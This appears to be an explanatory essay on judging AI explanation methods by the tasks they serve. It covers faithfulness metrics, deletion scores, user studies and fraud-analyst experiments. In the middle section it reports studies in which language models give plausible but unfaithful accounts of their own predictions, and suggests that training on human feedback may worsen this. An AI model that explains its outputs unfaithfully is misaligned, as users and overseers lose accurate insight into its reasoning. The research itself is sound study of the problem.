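# Judging AI explanations by the task they serve: task-specific criteria and why they are hard to optimise

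## What explanation methods produce and how they are tested

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns information meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Banks, hospitals and fraud teams use these methods because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly off a complex model. The law sometimes requires reasons too. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered or scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

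Researchers disagree about how to judge explanations. Many score an explanation on a general property, most often how accurately it reflects the model. Others give it to people who do a specific job, such as loan officers or fraud analysts, and measure whether they do the job better.

### One loan decision, four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a bank whose model rejects an applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 a year and $10,000 of debt. For this applicant, SHAP, one of the two attribution methods that come up most often, returns −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for the income, −0.15 for the debt and +0.10 for the length of employment, where a negative number means the feature counted towards rejection. LIME, the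 other method, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input, and takes the influences from the simple model.

SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. In its simplest version, it starts with a reference applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much the model's score changes with each switch. The change can depend on which features have already been switched, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages add up to the total difference in score between the applicant and the reference, which here is −0.65 if the four features are the entire input.

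This way of dividing up the score may not suit the person who reads the result. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the entry for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

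An example-based explanation shows the person another case instead of a list of weights. The best-known form is the counterfactual, a similar case that gets a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the standard loan example, in which a bank refuses an applicant because she earns £30,000 and would have made an offer if she earned £45,000. People can easily read too much into a counterfactual. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a 32-year-old learns that she would get her loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She might plan to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the counterfactual described a 32-year-old on her present income, and a complex model may treat an older, better-paid applicant differently.

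Written rationales give reasons in sentences. In the first loan case, a language model turns the SHAP values into a reply to the applicant and adds that an income of around $50,000 might bring the income contribution close to zero. That figure does not follow from the four attributions, which concern only the applicant's actual income, and checking it would require running the prediction model again. A language model can also make the prediction itself. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three open models 21 fields from LendingClub loan records and asked, in a single prompt, for a repayment probability and a brief explanation. This set-up does not ensure that the stated reasons produced the probability.

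Other methods examine a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They then try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a language model had read the loan application, an analyst might find an active feature labelled something like "missed payments". This would suggest that the concept was present in the computation, but not that the decision depended on it.

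### Faithfulness, plausibility and forward simulation

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an older definition, which refers to the model's "true reasoning process" instead of its behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

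Since nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, researchers fall back on indirect tests. Write s(x) for the strength of the model's support for its output on input x, and R for the set of features that an explanation picks out. Two common measures are:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the features the model needs should weaken the output. It should also have low sufficiency, because those features should be enough to produce the output on their own. A model might reject anyone with a low credit score or a low income. For an applicant with both, an explanation that names only the credit score does perfectly on sufficiency but gets zero on comprehensiveness, because the low income keeps the rejection in place. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures,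 and a third that checks attributions against the effects of small changes to the input, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. They hold that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting, and that "more faithful" is an incomplete claim unless it names a measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness can only be a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs.

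An explanation can be plausible but false. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open language models whether each input to a financial prediction would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values for the same models' predictions. On loan repayment, the two agreed for between 3 and 8 of the 12 numerical features, depending on the model and the prompt; guessing would match 4. In a bankruptcy task, two models answered "positive" for the feature that mattered most to their own predictions, but the SHAP values showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect that the models base their answers on words in the feature names, such as "cash" and "profit". Such answers are convincing because a reader would have guessed the same. SHAP values are estimates and the models date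 from 2024, so the agreement rates are no guide to current systems. The risk may still be general, because *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback could make models' explanations of themselves less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge mistakes it for the reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

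An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a counterfactual that matches the model's decision boundary perfectly but requires a change of age or race. Our loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved someone identical but ten years older. This would be useful to an auditor looking for age discrimination, but the applicant can't act on it.

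In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If the model rejects the loan applicant, "reject" is the correct answer even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, regard this as a very direct measure of faithfulness and also a measure of whether people understand the explanation, since a participant needs a faithful explanation and has to understand it to succeed. They add that if the model is simple enough, a person can get the answers right by applying its parameters mechanically, without knowing what the model is for. A more practical limitation is that a loan officer can normally see the model's output already and needs to judge whether it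 is right.

### Three levels of evaluation

The standard classification of these tests, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorts them by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or a shorter part of it | High: experts' time and careful experimental design | Whether the explanation improves the result that the system exists to produce |
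| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate: more participants available, at lower pay | General qualities, such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | None; a formula stands in for quality | Low: no participants and no ethics approval | How a method scores on the formula |

For the bank, an application-grounded test would compare the decisions loan officers make with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations that people have written for one another. Their human-grounded tests include forward simulation and asking people which of two explanations they find better. Functionally-grounded measures include comprehensiveness, sufficiency and how few features an explanation uses.

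*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment at the human-grounded level for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. The researchers recruited 8,860 adults online, showed each of them five hypothetical credit decisions, and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging each one. One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm and judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Another saw the features the algorithm used, their importance and the exact decision rule. That rule was faithful because it was the algorithm's own, yet this group scored 7 percentage points lower, while the share who felt confident about challenging a decision was 4 points higher. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any explanation was better than none. The participants were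 also not loan officers or real applicants with money at stake.

Success at the application-grounded level does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and discount the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, but every highlight would still be a false claim about what the model relied on. Passing an application-grounded test therefore does not imply passing tests at the other two levels. A bank that must give truthful reasons by law needs evidence of faithfulness even if its loan officers make better decisions with the tool.

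Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results from each level of evaluation to inform the others. A simplified task is a good substitute only if it keeps the factors that matter in the real one, and a high score on a formula means little unless methods that score well also perform well in use. They imagined a table of real tasks against methods, with performance in the cells. If enough cells were filled, statistical techniques like those behind film recommendations could find the hidden dimensions that make tasks alike and predict which method would suit a new task. They guessed that these dimensions might include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs the reason for one decision or a general pattern. They recognised that filling the table would be difficult, because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

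They hold that people need explanations when part of the problem cannot be fully specified. A bank may want a fair model, for instance, without being able to write down everything that fairness requires. This creates a further difficulty, because a formula for the quality of an explanation has to stand in for a purpose that nobody could turn into a formula.

### What researchers test in practice

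Most machine-learning research on explanations goes no further than functionally-grounded evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers published in 2023 and 2024 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. About 4% claimed to simulate a user study instead of running one. The analysis did not cover research on human-computer interaction, which appears at other venues and includes user studies more often.

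A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded each paper by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and each question was checked only about once. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 56% and 11% is probably too wide for coding errors to explain. The count also relies on what papers claim, so it may include poor faithfulness tests.

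The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share had checked correctness by comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions. Only 35.3% had used a quantitative metric, and 11.8% (four people) had run a user study. Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because there were few respondents and they may already have been enthusiasts. It does suggest that people judge an explanation's value without measuring it.

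Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat every automated metric as a hypothesis about a specific task and check it against people doing that task before relying on it. Researchers who accept this must still decide what makes an explanation better and find out whether a method can be improved by that standard.

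## Whether faithfulness scores and user ratings predict usefulness

The argument for judging explanations by a task has three premises:

1. People produce explanations of a model for a purpose, such as deciding a loan application or finding a fault in the model.
2. An explanation is good for that purpose to the extent that people achieve the purpose better with it than without it.
3. General faithfulness scores and users' ratings do not track this improvement.

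If all three claims are true, researchers should compare explanations by a task criterion, meaning a measurable outcome of a specified task, such as money lost or errors found. Several experiments have tested whether general scores and ratings predict such outcomes. The claims about purpose and improvement are closer to definitions, but they also need some qualification.

### Purposes and improvements

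Most people who use explanation methods have a purpose. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where respondents could name several goals, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to enhance trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding can also be an end in itself, and they exempt work on model internals that mainly aims at scientific knowledge from their criticism of the field. A task criterion is of little use for such work unless someone turns the understanding into a test, for example of whether a scientist can now predict what the model will do.

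One explanation may also serve several purposes that conflict. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. Suppose a lender rejected our applicant because of her race but told her to reduce her debt. The advice might help her get a loan elsewhere, so the notice would do well on a criterion that counted later approvals, but it would be worthless as a check on discrimination. Someone has to decide which purpose matters before anyone can measure whether the notices have improved.

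Measuring improvement also requires a comparison group, usually a prediction-only arm, in which users see the model's output but no explanation. The outcome must also be worth increasing. Trust is a doubtful candidate, although more than half of the survey respondents wanted to enhance it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, because users can rely on a system too much as well as too little.

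### What a deletion score measures

Deletion is one of the most widely used faithfulness scores for feature attributions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes how it works for images. The evaluator masks pixels in groups, starting with those the explanation ranks most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Confidence falls steeply if the ranking is good, so a lower score is better. Unlike comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting one set of features, deletion tests the whole ranking.

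A model with four inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a bank calculates the case for rejecting an applicant as

s = debt + 3 × missed payments + recent credit applications + open loans

where debt is in thousands of dollars. Our applicant has $10,000 of debt, two missed payments, three recent credit applications and one open loan, so s = 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20. Explanation A ranks the inputs in the order debt, missed payments, recent applications, open loans. Explanation B ranks them in the order missed payments, recent applications, debt, open loans.

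The formula needs a value for every input, so the evaluator has to replace each deleted input with something, and the simplest choice is zero. Under explanation A, the evaluator first sets the debt to zero, and s falls from 20 to 10. The next three deletions reduce it to 4, 1 and 0. The average of these five values, a rough measure of the area under the curve, is 7. The same procedure gives 9.2 for explanation B, so A is more faithful by this score.

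The evaluator could instead replace each value with the average among applicants who barely qualified for a loan. Suppose those averages are $9,000 of debt, no missed payments, one recent credit application and one open loan.

| Replacement value | Explanation | s before and after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A | 20, 10, 4, 1, 0 | 7.0 |
| Zero | B | 20, 14, 11, 1, 0 | 9.2 |
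| Applicants who just qualified | A | 20, 19, 13, 11, 11 | 14.8 |
| Applicants who just qualified | B | 20, 14, 12, 11, 11 | 13.6 |

Now B has the better score, although the model, the applicant and the two explanations haven't changed. Both rankings are correct, because debt contributes most to her total, but she owes barely more than people who got a loan, and most of the gap between her and them comes from her missed payments.

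The purpose of an explanation can settle which comparison to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a credit notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the reference should reflect the standard for approval, preferably near the cutoff. One example method in the official interpretation of the rules compares the applicant with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. On this reasoning, the notice should follow explanation B. In practice, people may choose the reference more loosely. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices that allows several references, but they illustrated it with a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

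In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that, for linear models, the attribution methods with the best deletion scores depend on how the evaluator alters the input. If the evaluator sets features to zero, the best methods include occlusion and a method that multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it. If the evaluator adds random noise, the best methods are saliency and SmoothGrad, which use the sensitivity alone. This is because the effect of setting an input to zero depends on its value, whereas the effect of adding noise to it in a linear model does not. The team then scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard image classifier. The ranking again depended heavily on how the input was altered, so a developer could choose an alteration that favours her own method.

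Replacement can also give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. In the example, setting the debt to zero produces an applicant who has an open loan but owes nothing. The simple formula can still handle this, but a complex model may respond erratically, and then a fall in its output does not show that the deleted feature mattered. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements for pixels either left much of the information in the image or made the image very unlike a real one. They also examined insertion, the reverse procedure, which restores the most important pixels to an empty image. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images far outside the range of normal photographs. They propose a replacement tailored to each model, which reduces the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic.

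### Faithfulness scores and people's performance

Even a well-designed deletion score only describes how an explanation relates to a model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether it also predicts how much people learn from the explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. During training, one group saw only the images and answers, while the others also saw a heatmap from one of six attribution methods. Nobody saw a heatmap during the tests, because it might have given away the answer. After screening, the analysis covered 723 people, about 30 for each condition in each scenario.

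The measure of usefulness is a ratio:

Utility-K = accuracy after training on K examples with explanations ÷ accuracy after the same training without them

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here is about their average over the three sessions. In the first session of one experiment, people who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining image models, correctly predicted 77.6% of the answers, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations. The ratio is 1.39 for that session and 1.34 over all three.

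That experiment used a model meant to tell huskies from wolves but which relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, participants had to discover how a model distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts. The last experiment used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the model got half wrong.

| Scenario | Grad-CAM | Saliency | Best score | Methods significantly better than no explanation |
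|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Leaves | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.13 (saliency, SmoothGrad) | Saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
| ImageNet foxes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 (saliency) | None |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for finding the husky model's bias but the least useful for the foxes, where no method beat the baseline. Saliency was one of the weakest methods for the husky model but tied for first on the leaves. So a user could not have relied on a single ranking of these methods to choose one for each task.

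Colin and colleagues then compared the Utility scores with deletion scores for the same methods and datasets. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. The possible negative relation deserves little weight because each scenario had only six methods, and with six points a correlation needs to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance. The deletion scores also depended on what replaced the deleted parts of the input. The result does show that a good deletion score did not guarantee participants a useful explanation.

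The heatmaps' failure on the foxes was easier to predict from how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes than from the heatmaps' complexity, which didn't account for it. A heatmap can show that the model used a fox's ears, but not whether it used their size, shape or colour. If this explains the failure, a more faithful heatmap would not have helped, because people needed a different kind of information.

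These participants never had to make a decision with the model's help. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to decision support. In the study, 320 lay people saw a photograph, an image classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar images from the training data. On everyday objects, people who saw similar images judged 76.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence score. On dog breeds, people who saw only the confidence score judged 61.7% correctly, compared with 57.2% for those who saw similar images and 56.7% for those who saw another type of heatmap.

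The automatic scores in this experiment measured whether a heatmap fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. They correlated poorly with people's accuracy. Such scores measure agreement with human expectations, so the result is evidence against scores of this kind, not against faithfulness scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also included a heatmap that highlighted the most prominent object in the picture without using the classifier. It did about as well as Grad-CAM. On unaltered photographs of everyday objects, people who saw any of the heatmaps, including this one, scored 6 to 8 percentage points above the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for people who saw only the confidence score. Some of the benefit of a heatmap may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, which a heatmap can do without being faithful to the classifier. On dog breeds, heatmaps brought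 no such benefit, and people scored below the classifier alone with or without one.

### User ratings and prediction tasks

Predicting a model's output is a form of forward simulation, so the experiment by Colin and colleagues is only a step towards real use. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether success at prediction carries over to decisions. They ran two experiments with the same pictures of food and the same simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time. In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw a plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted whether the AI would put the fat above a given percentage. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content against the percentage themselves, without seeing the true figure. Some had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw both the recommendation and an explanation. In one half of the session, the explanations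 showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and in the other half they listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

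People's preferences and trust both reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, most people preferred the list of ingredients, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The accuracy of people's predictions did not reveal this difference, since it was the same for both types of explanation. Overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly either, so the experiment does not show that one type is better in general. The types differed when the AI was wrong, which is when a human check matters most. The researchers repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

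The researchers attribute the reversal to differences in attention. People have to study the explanation to do the prediction task, but they can make a decision after only glancing at the recommendation. A small follow-up was consistent with this account. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

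The decision experiment also shows why a prediction-only arm is useful. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without help, 68% with the recommendation, and 74% with both the recommendation and an explanation. Without the prediction-only arm, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points instead of 6. People who saw explanations still did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given about 75%.

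Ratings could still be of some use if they separated informative explanations from empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but add no information. Participants chose the ages at which hypothetical people should claim their US Social Security pensions to get the largest total payout. One placebic explanation was that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The "actionable" version was that the person would live long and should file late to get higher monthly payments, a rule participants could reuse.

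The study split 189 participants into three equal groups. All of them saw the correct age after each of ten practice scenarios, and two groups also received explanations, either actionable or placebic. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without help. The actionable group was wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The advantage over the placebic group was statistically significant. The advantage over no explanation was significant for bonus money earned, but not for the size of the errors. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

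Other ratings in the study were more informative. People who felt better prepared by the practice section, or who thought the explanations had more explanatory power, made smaller errors in the test (correlations of −0.39 and −0.32). But the groups did not differ significantly on either rating, so a developer could not have used these ratings to tell which explanation worked better. The researchers also could not establish that the groups were equal on explanatory power, so a larger study might find that users can detect an empty explanation if the question is specific enough.

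Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern when people learned chess tactics. A placebic explanation might be that a move was the most advantageous, while an actionable one might be that it attacked the king and a rook at once. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given actionable explanations did better on the test puzzles than those given placebic ones. This evidence is weaker because the advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was not significant, and the analysis kept only 208 of 371 test attempts after the team removed those that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

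In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and measured how well people learned a subject. The results therefore concern what ratings can measure and do not compare methods for explaining machine-learning models. They are still a reason to be cautious about any rating that nobody has checked against performance, such as a fraud analyst's confidence or a preference that developers use to train a model.

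### When users need the truth about the model

These results count against particular faithfulness scores, but faithfulness can be important even if its usual measures are poor. Some tasks require it. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses race has failed if she reaches a false answer, however clear and helpful she found the explanation. A developer fixing an error needs to know what caused it, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation could hide the cause and misdirect the correction. A criterion that measures whether these users reach the right conclusion about the model will already penalise explanations that mislead them.

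*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful if an observer who reads it can better anticipate what the model will do with similar inputs. The test is whether the observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question better with the explanation than without it. This has the same form as a test with a prediction-only arm. An explanation that is faithful in this sense is by definition useful to someone whose job is to anticipate what the model will do.

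The defence also applies to users who have no interest in the model itself. An unfaithful explanation can improve decisions by luck or persuasion, and the benefit may vanish when conditions change. Suppose the model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them comes with explanations that highlight the animal's head. These look sensible, so people accept the model's answers. As long as wolves appear in snow and huskies do not, the answers are right, and a test on such photographs would show that the explanations improved people's decisions. But when someone photographs a husky in the snow, the model answers "wolf", the explanation again highlights the head, and the user accepts a mistake that a faithful explanation would have helped her to catch. The task-based test could not have revealed this problem, because its photographs included no huskies in snow.

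Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly argues for keeping faithfulness as a separate requirement because unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model's outputs and hide the ways it fails. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (how far an explanation helps users achieve their goals) as complementary dimensions of quality.

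Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. In one of their examples, a heatmap correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion and learns nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. They add that faithfulness may not be required when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

This exception applies to most decision support. Faithfulness matters to a loan officer mainly because it is a reason to expect that an explanation that helps today will keep helping with new applicants. A bank could get more direct evidence by repeating the test on a different population. But it cannot test every change in advance, and some failures are too rare to show up in a trial of ordinary size.

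The original argument holds in a narrower form. Developers who say that an explanation method helps people with a task need evidence from that task, or a score validated against it. Deletion scores, satisfaction and preference have not been validated in this way. Faithfulness still matters when people use an explanation to learn about a model, because the criterion must then include whether what they learn is true. When people use an explanation to make decisions, a good result applies to the conditions of the test, and they need some further reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

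Researchers also have to consider the task when they measure faithfulness. In the loan example, explanations A and B were both accurate, and researchers could not use the deletion score to choose between them until someone had decided what the applicant needed to know.

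## Building a criterion from a real task: two studies of fraud review

Two experiments on card fraud show how researchers can turn a job into a test of explanations. Both used real transactions from the same large online retailer, the retailer's own fraud model and the same three professional analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that the analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' ordinary work and found that the score made them more accurate. Neither study found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved decisions.

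The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, along with a few that special rules flag. They see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the sale, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. Analysts most need help with these transactions, but the model is least certain about them.

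### The parts of a task criterion

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs a real task, a measure that matches the organisation's goals, real data, real users, and a way to isolate the explanation's effect. Designing such a test for fraud review means making six choices.

| Part | In fraud review | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| User | A professional fraud analyst | Lay people may lack the knowledge to use an explanation or to dismiss it |
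| Decision and actions | Approve, reject or escalate | Without the option to escalate, an analyst who is unsure has to guess |
| Data | Transactions awaiting review, 15% of them fraudulent | The fraud rate affects how suspicious analysts are and what an accuracy figure means |
| Payoffs | The money gained or lost for each combination of decision and truth | Accuracy counts a missed $1,000 fraud and a rejected $10 sale as equally bad |
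| Time | Seconds per decision, plus the senior analyst's time | A tool that improves decisions may still cost more than it saves |
| Comparison arms | Data only, score only, real explanations, placebo explanations | Without them, nobody can tell what caused an improvement |

Here the score-only arm is the prediction-only arm, and comparing it with the data-only arm shows what the score contributes. Even if analysts do better with explanations than with the score alone, the reason might be that having anything extra to look at makes them more careful, so a placebo arm tests for this.

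Amarasinghe and colleagues used two placebos that looked like the real explanations. The first listed features picked at random from those the model uses. The second listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the transaction's time stamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address, and marked each at random as raising or lowering the risk. If analysts do as well with these lists as with the real explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

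Some studies leave out the prediction-only arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which five anaesthesiologists looked for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthesiologists did better with a system that combined predictions with SHAP explanations than without it, but the researchers never tested the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses language models instead of human participants, also leaves out this arm. It compares cases with no AI advice to cases with both a prediction and an explanation, and acknowledges that the difference measures their combined effect.

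### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts information in three stages. The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions using only the data, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three methods. The methods were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The analysts could approve or reject a transaction but not escalate it. The researchers selected the sample so that about half the transactions were fraudulent.

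| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales rejected | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

On these figures, the score made the analysts' decisions worse, adding explanations made up most of the loss, and the analysts did best with neither. Most of the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although the team used a lenient threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. The fall from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant at that threshold (p = 0.08), but the gains from adding explanations to the score were not. For SHAP, the gain of 8.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 18 points,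 so the explanations may have had no effect or helped a good deal. The clearest result was that analysts were significantly faster in every arm with the score than with data alone.

Accuracy was low throughout because the analysts approved at least three quarters of the transactions when about half were fraudulent. Approving every transaction would have been about as accurate as the analysts were with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample may have contributed to this, since analysts used to a low fraud rate would expect the same here and approve too many transactions.

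Accuracy can also be misleading on a realistic sample. If 15% of transactions are fraudulent, someone who approves every transaction is right 85% of the time but catches no fraud.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured decisions in money. Percent Dollar Regret is the revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what it would have earned if every decision had been right. The calculation starts with the merchant's return on each dollar of a transaction and uses four quantities:

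- λ is the customer's future worth to the merchant, as a multiple of the current sale. Customers came back an average of 2.3 times in a year, and the team set λ at 3 to allow for several years.
- β is the chance that an honest customer gives up on the purchase after a rejection, instead of paying another way. The data could not settle this, so the team chose 0.5.
- δ is the chance that the merchant loses the customer's future business after a rejection. The analysts thought this unlikely, and the team chose 0.1.
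- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of its value. It covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge, and the risk of attracting more fraud or incurring penalties. The team chose 3 after consulting the analysts.

| Transaction | Decision | Return per dollar | With these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Approve | 1 + λ | 4.0 |
| Legitimate | Reject | (1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ | 3.2 |
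| Fraudulent | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudulent | Approve | −α | −3.0 |

The regret for a mistake is the return from the right decision minus the return from the one the analyst made. For a rejected legitimate sale, this is (1 + λ) − (1 − β) − (1 − δ)λ, which simplifies to β + δλ, or 0.8 per dollar. For an approved fraud, it is 0 − (−α) = α, or 3 per dollar. If v is the value of each transaction, the whole measure is:

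Percent Dollar Regret = [sum of (β + δλ)v over rejected legitimate sales + sum of αv over approved frauds] ÷ [sum of (1 + λ)v over all legitimate sales]

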